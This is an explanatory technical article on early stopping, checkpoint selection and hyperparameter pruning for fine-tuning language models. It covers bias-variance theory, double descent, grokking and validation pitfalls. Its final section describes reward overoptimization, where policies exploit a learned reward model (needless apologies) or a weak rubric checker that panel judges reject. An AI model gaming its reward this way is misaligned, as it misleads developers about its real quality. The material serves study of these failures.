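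The tuning system ALTO trains every setting for 5% of the planned steps and continues only the quarter with the lowest validation loss. Two further checks can end a run at any time. The first stops a run if training and validation loss rise together, which means that training has failed. The second stops a run for overfitting if validation loss is more than 10% above the smoothed training loss, and it keeps the best checkpoint. Both checks require the warning sign to appear at two evaluations in a row.

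By Dodge and colleagues' formula, 60 settings require the equivalent of 60 × 0.05 + 15 × 0.95 = 17.25 full training runs, so the ranking cut alone should save about 71%. Zuo and colleagues report that using all three checks reduced the number of training examples processed by 72–83% across seven combinations of model and dataset. The best validation loss stayed about the same as without the cuts. ALTO's speedup of up to 13.8 times also includes gains from better use of the hardware, so it does not measure the effect of pruning alone.

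After 5% of training, the correlation between the early and final rankings was above 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order. The quarter of settings that ALTO kept missed 20–40% of those that belonged there, but included the single best one in all seven cases. After only 2% of training, the correlation could be below 0.5, so cutting runs that early is much riskier.

The system's developers reported these results on the same seven combinations they used to choose the 5% cut. They also kept the learning rate constant, so the experiments could not show whether a setting that looks poor after 5% of training might improve more than the others when the rate decays near the end. A developer who uses a decaying schedule can check whether the early ranking holds by finishing a few of the runs that the rule would discard.

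Other recent work on LoRA tuning also tries to avoid full runs. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) recommends dropping unpromising ranges of learning rates early, then searching the better ones more closely. *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search* (2026) instead estimates how well a setting will do by training on part of the data. This can pick the wrong setting, much as cutting a run early can, if the best setting for part of the data is not the best for all of it.

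In fine-tuning for safety, the choice of score matters even more when runs end early. A developer who ranks runs by validation loss alone may cut the run that would have had the fewest harmful answers or the least over-refusal, and never find out. To avoid this, developers need to measure those behaviours before the first cut and make that cut late enough for differences to show.

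## Why can stopping early make a model better?

Stopping early saves computation, and an earlier checkpoint can also predict better than a later one. We can see why in linear regression, where the model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs and a short formula describes the whole course of training.

### Strong directions first

Here the loss is half the average squared error on the training set. Plotted against the weights, it is shaped like a bowl, with the least-squares solution at the lowest point. Gradient descent moves independently along each of the bowl's perpendicular axes, so we can follow a single axis. If w is the position along that axis and ŵ is the position of the least-squares solution, the loss at w is ½λ(w − ŵ)² above its lowest value. The curvature λ is the average squared size of the inputs along the axis, so it is large in directions where the inputs vary a lot and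 small where they hardly vary.

The slope at w is λ(w − ŵ), so one step with learning rate η gives:

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηλ(w_t − ŵ)

Each step multiplies the remaining distance to ŵ by 1 − ηλ. If training starts from zero and ηλ is below 1, the position after t steps is:

w_t = (1 − (1 − ηλ)^t) · ŵ

The factor in front of ŵ is the fraction of the least-squares solution that training has recovered. With η = 0.5, ten steps recover 0.999 of it in a direction with λ = 1, but only 0.049 in a direction with λ = 0.01. Reaching 0.999 in the weaker direction takes nearly 1,400 steps.

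### Why the error has a minimum

Learning the weak directions last is useful because noise affects them most. When the inputs hardly vary along a direction, small errors in the labels can change the fitted weight a lot. Suppose each of the n training labels is the true value plus an independent random error with variance σ². The least-squares weight then has variance σ²/(nλ) around the true weight, which is 100 times as large for λ = 0.01 as for λ = 1.

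If a is the true weight, the expected squared error after t steps is:

(1 − ηλ)^(2t) · a² + (1 − (1 − ηλ)^t)² · σ²/(nλ)

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the true weight that training has not yet recovered. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise that training has already fitted. Write q for (1 − ηλ)^t, which falls from 1 towards 0 during training, and v for σ²/(nλ). The error is then q²a² + (1 − q)²v. At the start, bias falls quickly while variance has hardly begun to grow. Near the end, almost no bias is left to remove but variance is still growing. The error is therefore lowest somewhere in between, at q = v/(a² + v), which corresponds to:

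t = ln(1 + a²/v) / (−ln(1 − ηλ))

The exceptions are a true weight of exactly zero, where any training does harm, and labels without noise, where training can continue indefinitely.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 examples with noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The true weight is 1 in the strong direction (λ = 1) and 0.5 in the weak one (λ = 0.01).

| Steps | Error, strong direction | Error, weak direction | Total |
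|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.229 | 0.239 |
| 45 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.444 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| No limit | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Stopping after 45 steps gives about a fifth of the error of unlimited training. The best stopping time for the strong direction alone is about seven steps, so a single stopping time is a compromise between directions. With many directions, the total error can fall, rise and fall again, which is one way double descent can arise.

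The table shows errors in the weights. In the weak direction, the resulting prediction errors are smaller because the inputs hardly vary there. Fully fitting each direction adds σ²/n to the average squared prediction error, regardless of that direction's curvature. This is only 0.01 in this example, but 50 weak directions would add 0.5. Early stopping therefore helps most when a model has many weak directions relative to the number of examples. There is little to gain when examples far outnumber weights, as Amari and colleagues concluded from an asymptotic analysis.

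### How stopping compares with a penalty on the weights

Ridge regression is an older way to limit the effect of noise. It adds a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights, to the average squared error and finds the exact minimum. In a direction with curvature λ, it keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of the least-squares solution.

Ridge regression with α = 1/(ηt) is the natural match for t steps of gradient descent, because both methods then keep about ηtλ of the solution in very weak directions. For ten steps with η = 0.5, this gives α = 0.2. In the direction with λ = 0.01, ridge regression keeps 0.048, almost the same as early stopping. In the direction with λ = 1, it keeps only 0.83, while early stopping keeps 0.999.

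Early stopping and ridge regression are similar but not identical. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that the result of each gradient descent step exactly solves a least-squares problem whose penalty differs between directions. In the example, ten steps are equivalent to a penalty of about 0.001 on the strong direction and 0.19 on the weak one, whereas ridge regression applies 0.2 to both.

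They also compare the two methods' risks, meaning their expected squared errors. They let the steps become infinitely small, so that training time t is the number of steps multiplied by their size, and prove that for every t:

risk of stopping at time t ≤ 1.6862 × risk of ridge regression with α = 1/t

The proof bounds bias and variance separately. In every direction, the bias of early stopping is at most that of ridge regression. Early stopping keeps at most 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge regression keeps, so its variance is at most 1.2985², or 1.6862, times as large.

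This result holds for any inputs and any true weights, provided the noise has constant variance and is uncorrelated between examples. It covers errors in the weights and in predictions for the training inputs. For new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove the bound only on average over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. With the same averaging, the risk at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.2147 times the risk at the best ridge penalty, so early stopping comes close to a perfectly tuned penalty on average but never beats it. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the difference at the best settings was 0.4%.

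The advantage of early stopping over ridge regression is mainly computational. A single training run covers the whole range from strong to weak shrinkage, so a developer can compare its checkpoints instead of computing a new ridge solution for each penalty.

### How long should training last?

The formula for the best time to stop depends on the true weight and the noise level, which developers usually don't know. Mathematicians faced the same difficulty in the 1970s in inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred and noisy one. A classic method for these problems, Landweber iteration, is gradient descent on the squared error. It converges to the solution if the data are exact, but *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) describes how noise makes it approach the solution for a while and then move away.

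The standard remedy is the discrepancy principle, which stops the iteration once the remaining misfit is about as large as the noise. Fitting the data more closely would mean fitting the noise. The rule needs no held-out data, but you have to know the noise level. An engineer may know it for a measuring instrument, but a developer seldom knows it for labels written by people.

Later work extends the analysis to kernel regression, which can fit curved functions. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. Gradient descent again learns strong directions before weak ones. Here each direction is a pattern across inputs, and the strong patterns are usually the smooth ones.

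Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, derive a stopping time by comparing two training paths with the same starting point. One uses the m available examples, and the other is an imaginary path with unlimited data. The imaginary path leads to the true function, while the real one usually ends at a function that overfits. The gap between the paths grows with time and is the variance, and the distance from the imaginary path to the true function is the bias. With a constant learning rate, their stopping time is:

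t = m^(1/(2r + 2)), rounded up

Here r measures how much of the true function is made up of the kernel's strong patterns. For r = ½, the formula gives 10 steps for 1,000 examples and 100 steps for a million. More data allow longer training because the noise averages out. For r = 2, the formula gives only 10 steps even for a million examples, because the strong patterns make up most of the function.

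Yao and colleagues assume independent examples, squared error, and limits on the size of the labels and the kernel. They describe their error rates as suboptimal, and a developer who does not know r cannot use the formula. But their analysis shows that the error rate of early stopping keeps improving as the true function gets smoother, whereas that of ridge regression stops improving beyond a certain smoothness. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) proves that ridge regression has this limit for inverse problems.

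Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, replace the unknown r with quantities that a developer can compute from the training data. Let s be the sum of all step sizes so far, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the curvatures, which come from the similarities between the training inputs. After some rearrangement, their rule is to continue as long as:

(σ²/n) · Σᵢ min(1, sλᵢ) ≤ 1/(4e²s)

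Each term min(1, sλᵢ) is roughly the fraction of the signal in direction i that training has recovered, so the left side measures the variance so far. The right side shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound on the remaining bias. Training stops when the variance has grown to about the size of that bound.

For several common types of kernel, the error at that point is, with high probability, within a constant factor of the best that any method could guarantee. The proof assumes that the kernel can represent the true function and that large label errors are rare. The rule also requires the noise level σ, which Raskutti and colleagues estimated from the data in their simulations.

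Raskutti and colleagues compared their rule with a held-out method at sample sizes from 10 to 300, running 10,000 trials at each size. Their rule had lower error above about 50 examples. However, the comparison favored their rule, because the held-out method set aside half the data for validation and stopped at the first rise in error, and because the simulation used a kernel that suited the true function. They say it is unclear how well their rule works with an unsuitable kernel, and that the held-out method might be more robust. In *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, Averyanov and Celisse (2020) later adapted the discrepancy principle to kernel regression. In their simulations, it performed about as well as cross-validation, which rotates the validation set through the data and so wastes less of it.

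### Why wrong labels come last

Learning strong patterns first can also protect a model from wrong labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove this for a simple kind of dataset. The inputs form clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label, but up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. A network with one hidden layer starts from random weights and trains on this data by gradient descent on the squared error. If the network is wide enough and the clusters are tight and distinct enough, then after relatively few steps it predicts the true label for every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

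The explanation is similar to that for the linear case. Inputs in one cluster are nearly alike, so a change in the weights that raises the output for one raises it for all. Their shared label therefore lies along a strong direction. Fitting a single wrong label lies along a weak direction, because the network has to give one input a very different output from its near-identical neighbours. The proof also shows that the weights must move far to do this. For two inputs a distance ε apart whose labels differ by δ, the weights must move at least on the order of δ/ε from their starting point.

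The guarantee covers only modest amounts of label noise. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and ρ, the fraction of wrong labels in a cluster, must be at most an eighth of the smallest gap between two classes. This allows up to 25% wrong labels per cluster for two classes at −1 and 1, but less than 3% for ten evenly spaced classes.

In experiments on pictures of handwritten digits, the three researchers replaced up to half of the training labels with random ones and trained a four-layer network. With early stopping, the network still gave the true label for nearly all the training pictures. After 200 epochs, it had fitted the wrong labels and did worse on test pictures. This suggests the effect extends beyond the theorem's simple setting, but the proof does not cover a network that deep.

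The benefit of early stopping depends on wrong labels being a minority in every cluster. If annotators make the same mistake on most examples of one kind, the model will learn that mistake early because it is the strong pattern, so early stopping can't filter it out as it can inconsistent labels.

### A theory for fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work fairly well, so the best time to stop is earlier. In the linear case, training closes a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the distance between the starting weights and the least-squares solution. The error formula still holds if a stands for the distance from the starting weight to the true weight. In the earlier example, that distance was 0.5 in the weak direction and the best time was about 45 steps. If pretraining had reduced the distance to 0.1, the best time would be about two steps.

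In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) develop this idea for transformers, the networks behind current language models, to explain why two to five epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are by how similarly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the weights. In a very wide network, this kernel hardly changes during training. Fine-tuning then behaves almost like kernel regression on the difference between the pretrained model and the target, so the earlier theory of early stopping applies.

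The framework depends on strong assumptions. The network predicts a single number and is trained to minimize squared error, whereas language models usually learn to predict the next token with a different loss. The network must be wide enough, its learning rate must shrink as the width grows, and its attention layers use an unconventional scaling. Sun and Raskutti also assume that the kernel can represent the difference between the pretrained model and the target, which they say is purely for theoretical convenience.

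The proof's treatment of pretraining is perhaps the hardest part to reconcile with practice. The proof requires the pretrained weights to be close to their random initial values, which it derives from the network being very wide. This probably does not describe a language model pretrained on a very large body of text.

Under these assumptions, Sun and Raskutti prove that, with high probability, the mean squared error at the optimal stopping time is at most of the order of N^(−1/2), where N is the number of fine-tuning examples. Four times as much data therefore halves the bound. The result also holds when a developer adds a new output layer with random weights. Sun and Raskutti argue for stopping early because the pretrained model is already close to the target and because small changes in the kernel accumulate as training continues.

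The theory also predicts that error falls faster with more data if the kernel's curvatures shrink quickly from the strongest direction to the weakest. Sun and Raskutti tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion weights. In three regression tasks and three classification tasks, ranking the tasks by how quickly the curvatures shrank gave the same order as ranking them by the model's performance. This is weak support because the predicted differences between tasks are very small. By their formula, error should fall as N^(−0.50) for the slowest task and N^(−0.55) for the fastest. The order may also reflect differences in the tasks' difficulty.

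None of these experiments tested the theoretical stopping time, which Sun and Raskutti describe as "not directly computable in practice". Sun and Raskutti used held-out data to decide when to stop, and recommend that others do the same. They still expect the theoretical rule to do better if someone could compute it, but their evidence is the earlier simulation by Raskutti and colleagues. That simulation had at most 300 examples, and its held-out method set aside half of them.

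### Beyond the assumptions

No theorem here guarantees that early stopping will improve an ordinary deep network, because the proofs depend on directions whose curvatures stay fixed, or nearly fixed, during training. In a deep network of realistic width, the features it computes from its inputs can change substantially, so a direction that is weak at the start may become strong later.

The effect of stopping early also depends on the training algorithm. Many developers use methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, which can speed up learning in weak directions. In the extreme case, where the step size in each direction is inversely proportional to the curvature, the model learns in all directions at the same speed. Stopping early would then shrink all parts of the solution equally, rather than mainly the noisy ones.

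The theory also gives no reason to expect a model to be safest when its held-out loss is lowest. Bias and variance measure distance from the function that the fine-tuning data represent, and safe behaviour may be a different target. Suppose the pretrained weight along some direction was already the best for safety, and fine-tuning on the new task moves it away. The best stopping time for safety is then zero steps, even if the best for the task is 45. If the direction is also strong, most of the damage to safety happens in the first few steps, while the held-out task loss is falling fastest.

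## When does held-out loss pick the wrong moment?

Developers often use held-out loss to decide when to stop training. It takes little compute to measure and usually changes smoothly. But a low loss is seldom their final goal. They may want correct answers, text that people find helpful or a good starting point for more training, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss can be a poor choice for any of these.

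### How loss can rise while accuracy improves

Suppose a model answers 100 held-out yes-or-no questions at two checkpoints, and it gets a question right if it assigns the correct answer a probability above one half.

| Checkpoint | Right answers | Probability of the truth | Wrong answers | Probability of the truth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.70 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| B | 85 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

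The model gets five more answers right at B, yet its loss is higher because of the 15 remaining mistakes. Each has a loss of −ln 0.01 = 4.61, and together they make up 94% of the total loss. A mistake lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.49 or 0.01, but its loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Which checkpoint is better depends on how people will use the model. Someone who only reads the answers should prefer B. Someone who acts on the probabilities may prefer A, because B gives 15 false answers a probability of 99% each. Developers can correct some of this overconfidence after training. Dividing B's log-odds by 2.5 lowers its loss to 0.53 without changing its answers.

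Loss can also fall without any wrong answer becoming right. Suppose the correct next word rises in probability from 0.10 to 0.30 while a wrong one rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The loss drops from 2.30 to 1.20, but the wrong word is still more likely. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this pattern when the correct word had a near-synonym, such as "ashes" and "rubble" after "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to".

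A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. Near-synonyms have similar lists, so a training step that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other. In Prakash and Dontabhaktuni's approximation, the correct word gains on its rival at a rate proportional to 1 − G, where G measures how similar the two lists are. For "longing" and "yearning", G is 0.85, so the correct word gains nearly five times more slowly than in a pair with G = 0.30. They tested only ten hand-picked sentences on five models, so the study shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

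For longer answers, loss and quality can also differ because the loss measures how well the model predicts one example answer, and a good answer may be worded quite differently.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early family of models trained to follow instructions, on example answers to about 13,000 prompts for 16 epochs. The validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but further training still improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. OpenAI therefore chose the final supervised model by its reward-model score on the validation set, although a learned reward can also mislead. The gains probably did not come from memorising particular customers' requests, because no customer had prompts in both the training and validation sets.

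Overfitting did more harm to the same project's reward model. To train it, OpenAI had people rank several answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt together improved both validation loss and validation accuracy. Loss and accuracy probably agreed because the loss measures almost exactly what a reward model has to do, which is to predict which of two answers people prefer.

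In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 selected examples for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the model's answers, so they used 50 held-out prompts to pick checkpoints by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs. This method judges answer quality directly, but 50 prompts are few for telling neighbouring checkpoints apart. The people who wrote those prompts also wrote 200 of the training prompts, so the held-out set may have favoured checkpoints that suited their style. For the final test, Zhou and colleagues used prompts from other writers and from an online forum.

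### What later fine-tuning experiments found

Recent work has found the same disagreement in models that act in several steps, such as searching for information before answering. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares 11 runs in which a model learned to imitate a stronger one. In ten of them, the validation loss was lowest after the first epoch and rose with every later one. The checkpoint that completed the most held-out tasks always came from the third epoch or later. A patience rule on the loss would have ended most of these runs too soon.

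Chang and colleagues measured how much this kind of error lowers accuracy. From each completed run, they chose one checkpoint by validation loss, one by the number of correct generated answers, and one by agreement. The agreement rule, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints, then picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The table shows accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points above or below the last checkpoint, with 95% intervals.

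| Choice of checkpoint | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense questions, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |

Choosing a checkpoint by loss gave worse results than using the last one, so the loss must have picked checkpoints that were too early on average. More validation data helped little on the mathematics problems, because a larger set reduces chance error but doesn't change what the loss measures. Going from 32 examples to about 300 improved the choice by loss by only 0.05 points, with an interval that included zero, while the choice by correct answers improved by 0.32.

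The other two rules clearly beat the loss, but neither clearly beat the last checkpoint. Showing that selection by accuracy is better than selection by loss therefore doesn't show that selection is worthwhile. These runs were short and mostly used small mathematics datasets. The last checkpoint may be a worse choice in longer runs, or for behaviour that accuracy does not capture.

### Double descent

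In the cases so far, the held-out loss rose while another measure improved. Sometimes the held-out error itself gets worse for a while and then improves, which researchers call epoch-wise double descent. A patience rule may stop the run before the error improves again.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs after replacing some of the training labels with random wrong ones. With 20% wrong labels, the result depended on the size of the network:

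- In small networks that could not fit the training set, test error kept falling.
- In medium-sized networks that could only just fit it, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early helped.
- In large networks, test error fell, rose and fell again.

In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error was lower at the end than at the first minimum, so stopping at that minimum would have given a worse model.

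Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number. They expect predictions on new data to suffer when it is close to the number of training examples. There is then roughly one way for the network to fit all the labels, and fitting the wrong labels distorts its other predictions. With more training, a large network can reach solutions that fit the wrong labels and still do well on new data.

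*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* instead attributes double descent to parts of a network learning at different speeds. Their separate error curves can add up to one that falls a second time, as with the different directions in linear regression. The paper reports that scaling the step sizes for different parts of the network can remove double descent and make early stopping work better. If so, double descent cannot depend only on how many examples the network can fit. Both explanations may be partly right, since *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) traces the effect to an interaction between noise in the data and the course of training.

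The second fall also needs a large enough network. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), when 20% of the labels were wrong, only networks above a certain width showed it within 4,000 epochs.

### Grokking

In grokking, a model first memorises its training examples and learns the general rule only much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes this in a small transformer with about 400,000 weights that learned tables of arithmetic. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers go back to zero after 96. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The model trained on half of all possible equations and had to fill in the rest.

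Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. A stopping rule that checked the loss every 100 steps would need a patience of about 1,000 checks to reach the start of that second fall.

The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the model to learn the rule. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy stayed closer together. On another task, also with barely enough data, removing 1% of the data increased the median time to learn the rule by 40–50%.

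In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute grokking to the overall size of the weights. Plotted against that size, the training loss is L-shaped and the test loss is U-shaped, so a model with large weights can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. If training starts with weights that are too large, the model improves on new data only after the weights have shrunk.

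Neither double descent nor grokking is a good reason to prolong an ordinary fine-tuning run. Double descent appeared in networks trained from scratch for thousands of epochs on data with many wrong labels, and grokking took up to a million steps on tasks with an exact rule. LIMA's 15 epochs come to only about 470 steps at a batch size of 32. A long fine-tune on a small, noisy dataset comes closer to the conditions for double descent, but in the agent experiments the validation loss kept rising with no second fall. A developer who suspects a late recovery can test for it by continuing one run well after the loss starts to rise.

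### When validation data differ from real use

Even choosing by accuracy can give the wrong model if the validation examples do not resemble the ones the model will be used on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and drawings of the same objects. They hid one domain, trained on the others and tested the chosen model on the hidden one. For each of nine training methods, they tried 20 random settings and compared three ways of choosing among them. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

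One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label, but the relationship between colour and label changes between domains. A model that relies on colour can do well on the domains it trained on and badly on a new one. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to find features that work in every domain.

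| Source of the validation data | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Hidden test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

When IRM's settings were chosen with validation data from the training domains, its accuracy on Colored MNIST was barely better than guessing between two classes. Some of the 20 settings did far better, and choosing with validation data from the hidden domain identified them. Averaged across all datasets, the accuracy lost by choosing with training-domain data was much smaller, at 1.9 points for ordinary training, so the harm depends on how the domains differ.

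Leaving out one training domain at a time, to imitate a move to a new domain, did worse than the standard method. For ordinary training the gap was 3.2 points, about 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST. Preparing for one kind of change in the data does not help much if the next change is of a different kind.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the last row a valid way to evaluate a method, because it uses data from the domain that is supposed to be new. For that row, they also checked only the final checkpoint for each setting, so the comparison does not measure how much a better stopping time could gain. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports the same problem for checkpoints, some of which had high accuracy on validation data from the training domains but did poorly on the test domain. It suggests that misleading patterns in the validation set, like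 the colours here, are a major cause.

A developer with a real application can legitimately use validation data from the setting where the model will be used. For example, a hospital that plans to use a model trained elsewhere can label some of its own cases and choose a checkpoint on those, as long as it keeps other cases for the final test.

### When more training is still to come

A checkpoint that is best on its own may not be the best one to train further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights. Before fine-tuning, longer pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions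 than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on reasoning and question answering. The 3-trillion-token model performed about as well as one pretrained on half as much text.

The checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison, so Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could leave the model worse at the new task. Even with the learning rate tuned for each new task, very long pretraining made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks, and worse at the new task itself on two.

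They also analyse a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If someone later adds noise with variance γ² to its weights, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by at least:

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Here d is the number of inputs. Learning the feature lowers the loss by σ², but the noise can then damage that feature also, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. With d = 100 and γ² = 0.001, learning any feature weaker than 0.2 raises the loss overall. The features that a network learns last are again the ones that can make it worse, but here the noise comes from later changes to the weights instead of from the labels.

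Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because those models saw far fewer tokens per weight, but the experiments do not establish whether this ratio is the cause. Still, the results show that a falling held-out loss during pretraining does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning.

A similar conflict arises when supervised fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce answers that earned a reward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that more epochs of supervised fine-tuning kept improving the model's immediate scores but reduced how much it could gain from reinforcement learning afterwards. Validation loss rose over the same epochs and correlated strongly with those later gains, so it was a better guide to them than accuracy.

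The yes-or-no example suggests why. Suppose reinforcement learning samples eight answers to each question the model gets wrong. At checkpoint A, the right answer to these questions has a probability of 0.30, so at least one sample is right 94% of the time. Checkpoint B is more accurate overall, but on the questions it gets wrong, the right answer has a probability of only 0.01. At least one sample is then right only 8% of the time, so B rarely produces a right answer to reward and has less chance of correcting its mistakes.

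In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a report on a model for wireless communication problems, validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 during supervised fine-tuning and then rose to about 0.71. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than from an earlier one, which the report attributes to a loss of variety in the model's answers.

Processing checkpoints after training can change their ranking. *Post-hoc reversal* describes cases where checkpoints that look overtrained on their own become the better choice when developers combine several models, and finds that the effect is strongest on noisy data.

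### A test for choosing what to monitor

Developers can find out which measure to trust before they rely on it:

1. Decide which result matters, on which inputs, and after which further training or processing.
2. Finish one trial run without early stopping and save checkpoints throughout.
3. Measure that result directly on several checkpoints, including the last one and the one with the lowest loss.
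4. For each cheaper measure, see which checkpoint it would have picked and compare that checkpoint's result with the last one's.

Suppose a company is fine-tuning an assistant and cares most about how often customers approve of its answers. A trial run might give these figures:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Correct answers | Customer approval | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 52% | 55% | 1% |
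| 2 | 1.14 | 57% | 61% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 60% | 66% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.35 | 61% | 65% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 60% | 64% | 7% |

Held-out loss is lowest at epoch 1, where approval is nine points lower than at the end of training, so the company should not use loss to decide when to stop. The number of correct answers is highest at epoch 4, where approval is one point below its best. Counting correct answers is therefore a reasonable substitute for asking customers at every check, though the one-point gain over the last checkpoint may be chance. If no such substitute leads to a better checkpoint than the last one, the company can keep the last one or measure approval directly at fewer checks.

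Harmful answers need to be measured separately and have their own limit. If the company accepts at most 2% harmful answers, it has to stop at epoch 3, which it could not have worked out from the loss or the number of correct answers. It should also repeat the trial when it changes the training data, the intended users or the next stage of training, since any of these can change which measure works.

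## When should training on a learned reward stop?

In supervised fine-tuning, the held-out loss often starts rising before the model is at its best. In training on a learned reward, the usual held-out score may instead keep improving long after the model has begun to get worse.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

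1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of the time.

These scores are the proxy reward. They normally rise throughout training, because training adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, to maximise them. The gold reward rises with them at first, but often peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example of a cause, in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. A policy trained on that reward model can raise its score by apologising more, even when no apology is needed.

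### Why held-out prompts are not enough

When a reward model mistakenly favors needless apologies, measuring the proxy reward on held-out prompts does not reveal the problem, because the trained model's habit of apologizing carries over very well to new prompts. The developer needs a judge that does not share the reward model's error.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of score on the same held-out prompts. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and scientific questions. A second language model provided the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Every 25 steps, they scored answers to 300 held-out prompts with both the training checker and a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

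A weak checker's own score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, while the panel's score peaked around the middle of the run. A patience rule based on the checker's score would hardly have shortened the run. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical test questions, the model trained with the weak checker did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

The share of the weak checker's newly met medical criteria, counted since the previous evaluation, that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger checker, this share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving when training ended. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact position of the peaks is uncertain.

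### A gold reward made from another model

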